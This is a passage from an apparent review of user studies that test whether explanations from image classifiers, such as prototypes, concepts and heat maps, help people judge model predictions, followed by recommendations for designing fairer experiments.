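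Even ProtoPNet's explanations were of limited use for deciding when to trust it. If a model were right about 80% of birds and people responded as they did in this study, they would correctly judge whether the model was right for $0.8\times73.2+0.2\times46.4\approx67.8\%$ of its predictions. Someone who trusted every prediction would be right 80% of the time.

Kim and colleagues attribute the trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. This is plausible, but the study had no group that saw predictions without explanations. The researchers left it out because a prediction with neither an explanation nor a species name would give participants nothing to judge. Such a group would still have shown how much people trust a computer's answer by default, which is needed to tell how much of the trust came from the explanations.

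In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes side by side and tried to pick the correct class. This reduces the temptation to agree with a single claim. They succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM heat maps, while guessing would give 25%.

The models had classified all these images correctly. When the researchers repeated the task with images that the Grad-CAM network had misclassified, participants' accuracy fell to 26.4%, about the level of guessing. They did not run this version for the two prototype models, so the study doesn't show whether prototypes help people find the right answer when the model is wrong.

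Participants valued explanations even though the explanations had not reliably helped them find mistakes. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses, such as driving.

Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for covering only two prototype models and one dataset, for hiding the strength of each match, and for drawing patches as rectangles that can include irrelevant areas. They also argue that people use fine-grained rating scales differently. These objections apply most to the similarity ratings. Their own study avoids several of these problems but does not measure whether people can recognise a model's mistakes.

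### Finding out what a network relies on

Fel and colleagues, who developed CRAFT, tested whether its explanations help people learn how a model behaves. They used an existing test in which participants study images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predict its output on new images without seeing explanations. They compared CRAFT with ACE, six kinds of heat map and a group that had studied only images and predictions. The table shows accuracy averaged over three sessions.

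| Task | No explanation | Best heat map | ACE | CRAFT, concepts only | CRAFT, concepts and their locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% | 71.0% | 84.8% | 94.5% |
| Finding unfamiliar features of leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 78.6% | 84.6% | 86.1% |
| Understanding errors on red foxes and kit foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 52.2% |

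The 33-point improvement for huskies and wolves is impressive, especially because participants had to remember what they had learned. About ten of those points came from showing where each concept appeared. For leaves, CRAFT was clearly better than no explanation but only about one point better than the best heat map.

On the fox task, which was about understanding the model's failures, people scored almost eight points lower after studying CRAFT's concepts than after seeing only images and predictions. Fel and colleagues point out that no method clearly beat the baseline on this task, but the drop suggests that concepts may also have misled people.

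Achtibat and colleagues tested Concept Relevance Propagation, their channel-by-channel attribution method. They trained two classifiers, only one of which learned to use a thick black border as a clue. Participants looked at explanations for images with this border and judged whether it had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Influence correctly detected | Lack of influence correctly recognised |
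|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Including a classifier that ignored the border makes this test more convincing, because people who blamed every border would have scored 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Even with the best method, participants wrongly blamed the border in 27% of cases where it had no effect. They also knew which feature to look for, which someone investigating a real model often doesn't.

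Participants who saw integrated gradients reported the highest confidence, about 77%, although they did little better than guessing. People in the heat-map study that accompanied TCAV were similarly confident when they were wrong. Concept Relevance Propagation got the lowest ratings for clarity, although people who saw it gave the best answers. Asking people which explanation they find clear or convincing is therefore a poor way to choose between methods.

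Schrouff and colleagues showed 40 images to 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and asked whether a network would classify each image as a zebra. One group received only basic information about the network, a second also saw how much each concept mattered for zebras in general, and a third saw all of this and the concept scores for each image.

| Explanation | People | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Accuracy on the network's errors |
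|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% (6) | 68% |
| Global | 28 | 65% (7) | 68% |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% (9) | 74% |

Local scores helped people answer about five more of the 40 questions correctly, a large effect at about 1.7 times the typical spread between participants. But the improvement was not statistically significant on the 11 images the network had misclassified. Global explanations alone did not help and may have done slight harm.

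The large effect could also have arisen because the local scores partly reveal the network's answer, since each one measures a change in its zebra probability. For a cross between a zebra and a donkey, for instance, every concept scored zero, and the network answered "not zebra". A participant could learn to answer "no" whenever all the bars were short without understanding how the network uses stripes. The test of CRAFT avoided this problem by removing the explanations before people made their predictions. The zebra study also had no group with local explanations alone, so it doesn't show whether the global ones contributed anything.

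### From trust to better decisions

The participants in these studies were online workers, volunteers, and people who work in machine learning. The studies do not test whether a radiologist makes better diagnoses with a concept bottleneck, or whether an ornithologist identifies more birds with a part-prototype model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest asking experts such as ornithologists to use the explanations in their work.

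Experts might benefit more from these explanations because they know which features should matter, but they might also be better at finding reasons to believe a false match. Results from online workers cannot settle this, and neither can the knee experiment by Koh and colleagues, which used simulated corrections.

A study with experts should measure their decisions as well as their trust, and analyze decisions on correct and wrong predictions separately. Suppose a doctor uses a model to choose between two diagnoses in 100 cases, and the model is right in 80. Without explanations, she accepts 70% of its correct predictions and 50% of its wrong ones, which gives $56+10=66$ correct diagnoses. An explanation that raises both acceptance rates by 20 percentage points increases this to $72+6=78$, even though she accepts more wrong predictions.

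Her decisions have improved, but she now catches six of the model's 20 errors instead of ten. The explanation has only made her trust the model more, which helps while the model is usually right. If the model were right in only 40 of 100 cases at another hospital, the same explanation would lower her correct diagnoses from 58 to 54.

### Designing a fair test

A test can separate these effects by randomly assigning people to four groups that all see the same cases and predictions.

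| Group | What people see besides the prediction | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | Measures how well people do with the prediction alone |
| Simple alternative | Typical training images of the predicted class | Shows whether prototypes or concepts are better than plain examples |
| Real explanation | The prototype matches or concept contributions | Measures the effect of the method |
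| False explanation | An explanation in the same format with the wrong content | Shows whether the content matters |

The false explanation has to support the same prediction and look about as plausible as the real one. For a concept model, the researcher can swap the contributions of two concepts, which moves a large contribution from "spotted belly" to "red crown" without changing the total. For a prototype model, the researcher can show matches from another photograph of the same class. If people do equally well with real and false explanations, the benefit comes from having an explanation, not from its content. Tests with doctors should use past cases, and participants should learn afterwards which explanations were false.

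The cases must be new to the participants and must not have been used to choose the concepts or prototypes. They should include many wrong predictions. A random sample of 100 cases from a model that is right 90% of the time contains only about ten errors, too few for a reliable comparison. The researcher can include more errors, tell participants how common errors are in the test, and report the results for correct and wrong predictions separately. If $A_r$ and $A_w$ are people's accuracies on the two kinds of case and the model is normally right with probability $p$, their expected accuracy in ordinary use is

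$$pA_r+(1-p)A_w.$$

This assumes that people would respond the same way when errors are rarer. Researchers can check this by testing a smaller group with the normal error rate.

Participants who are asked to predict the model's output should study explanations first, then make their predictions without them, because an explanation may reveal the answer, as the zebra scores could. In a diagnosis task, the explanation should stay visible because the doctor would have it in practice.

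The number of participants should depend on the smallest improvement that would justify using the method. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 25 points, as in several of these studies, a study with about 100 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points in average accuracy. Researchers should choose the main outcome before collecting data. They should also record how long people take, because an explanation that adds half a minute to every case must improve decisions enough to justify the extra time.
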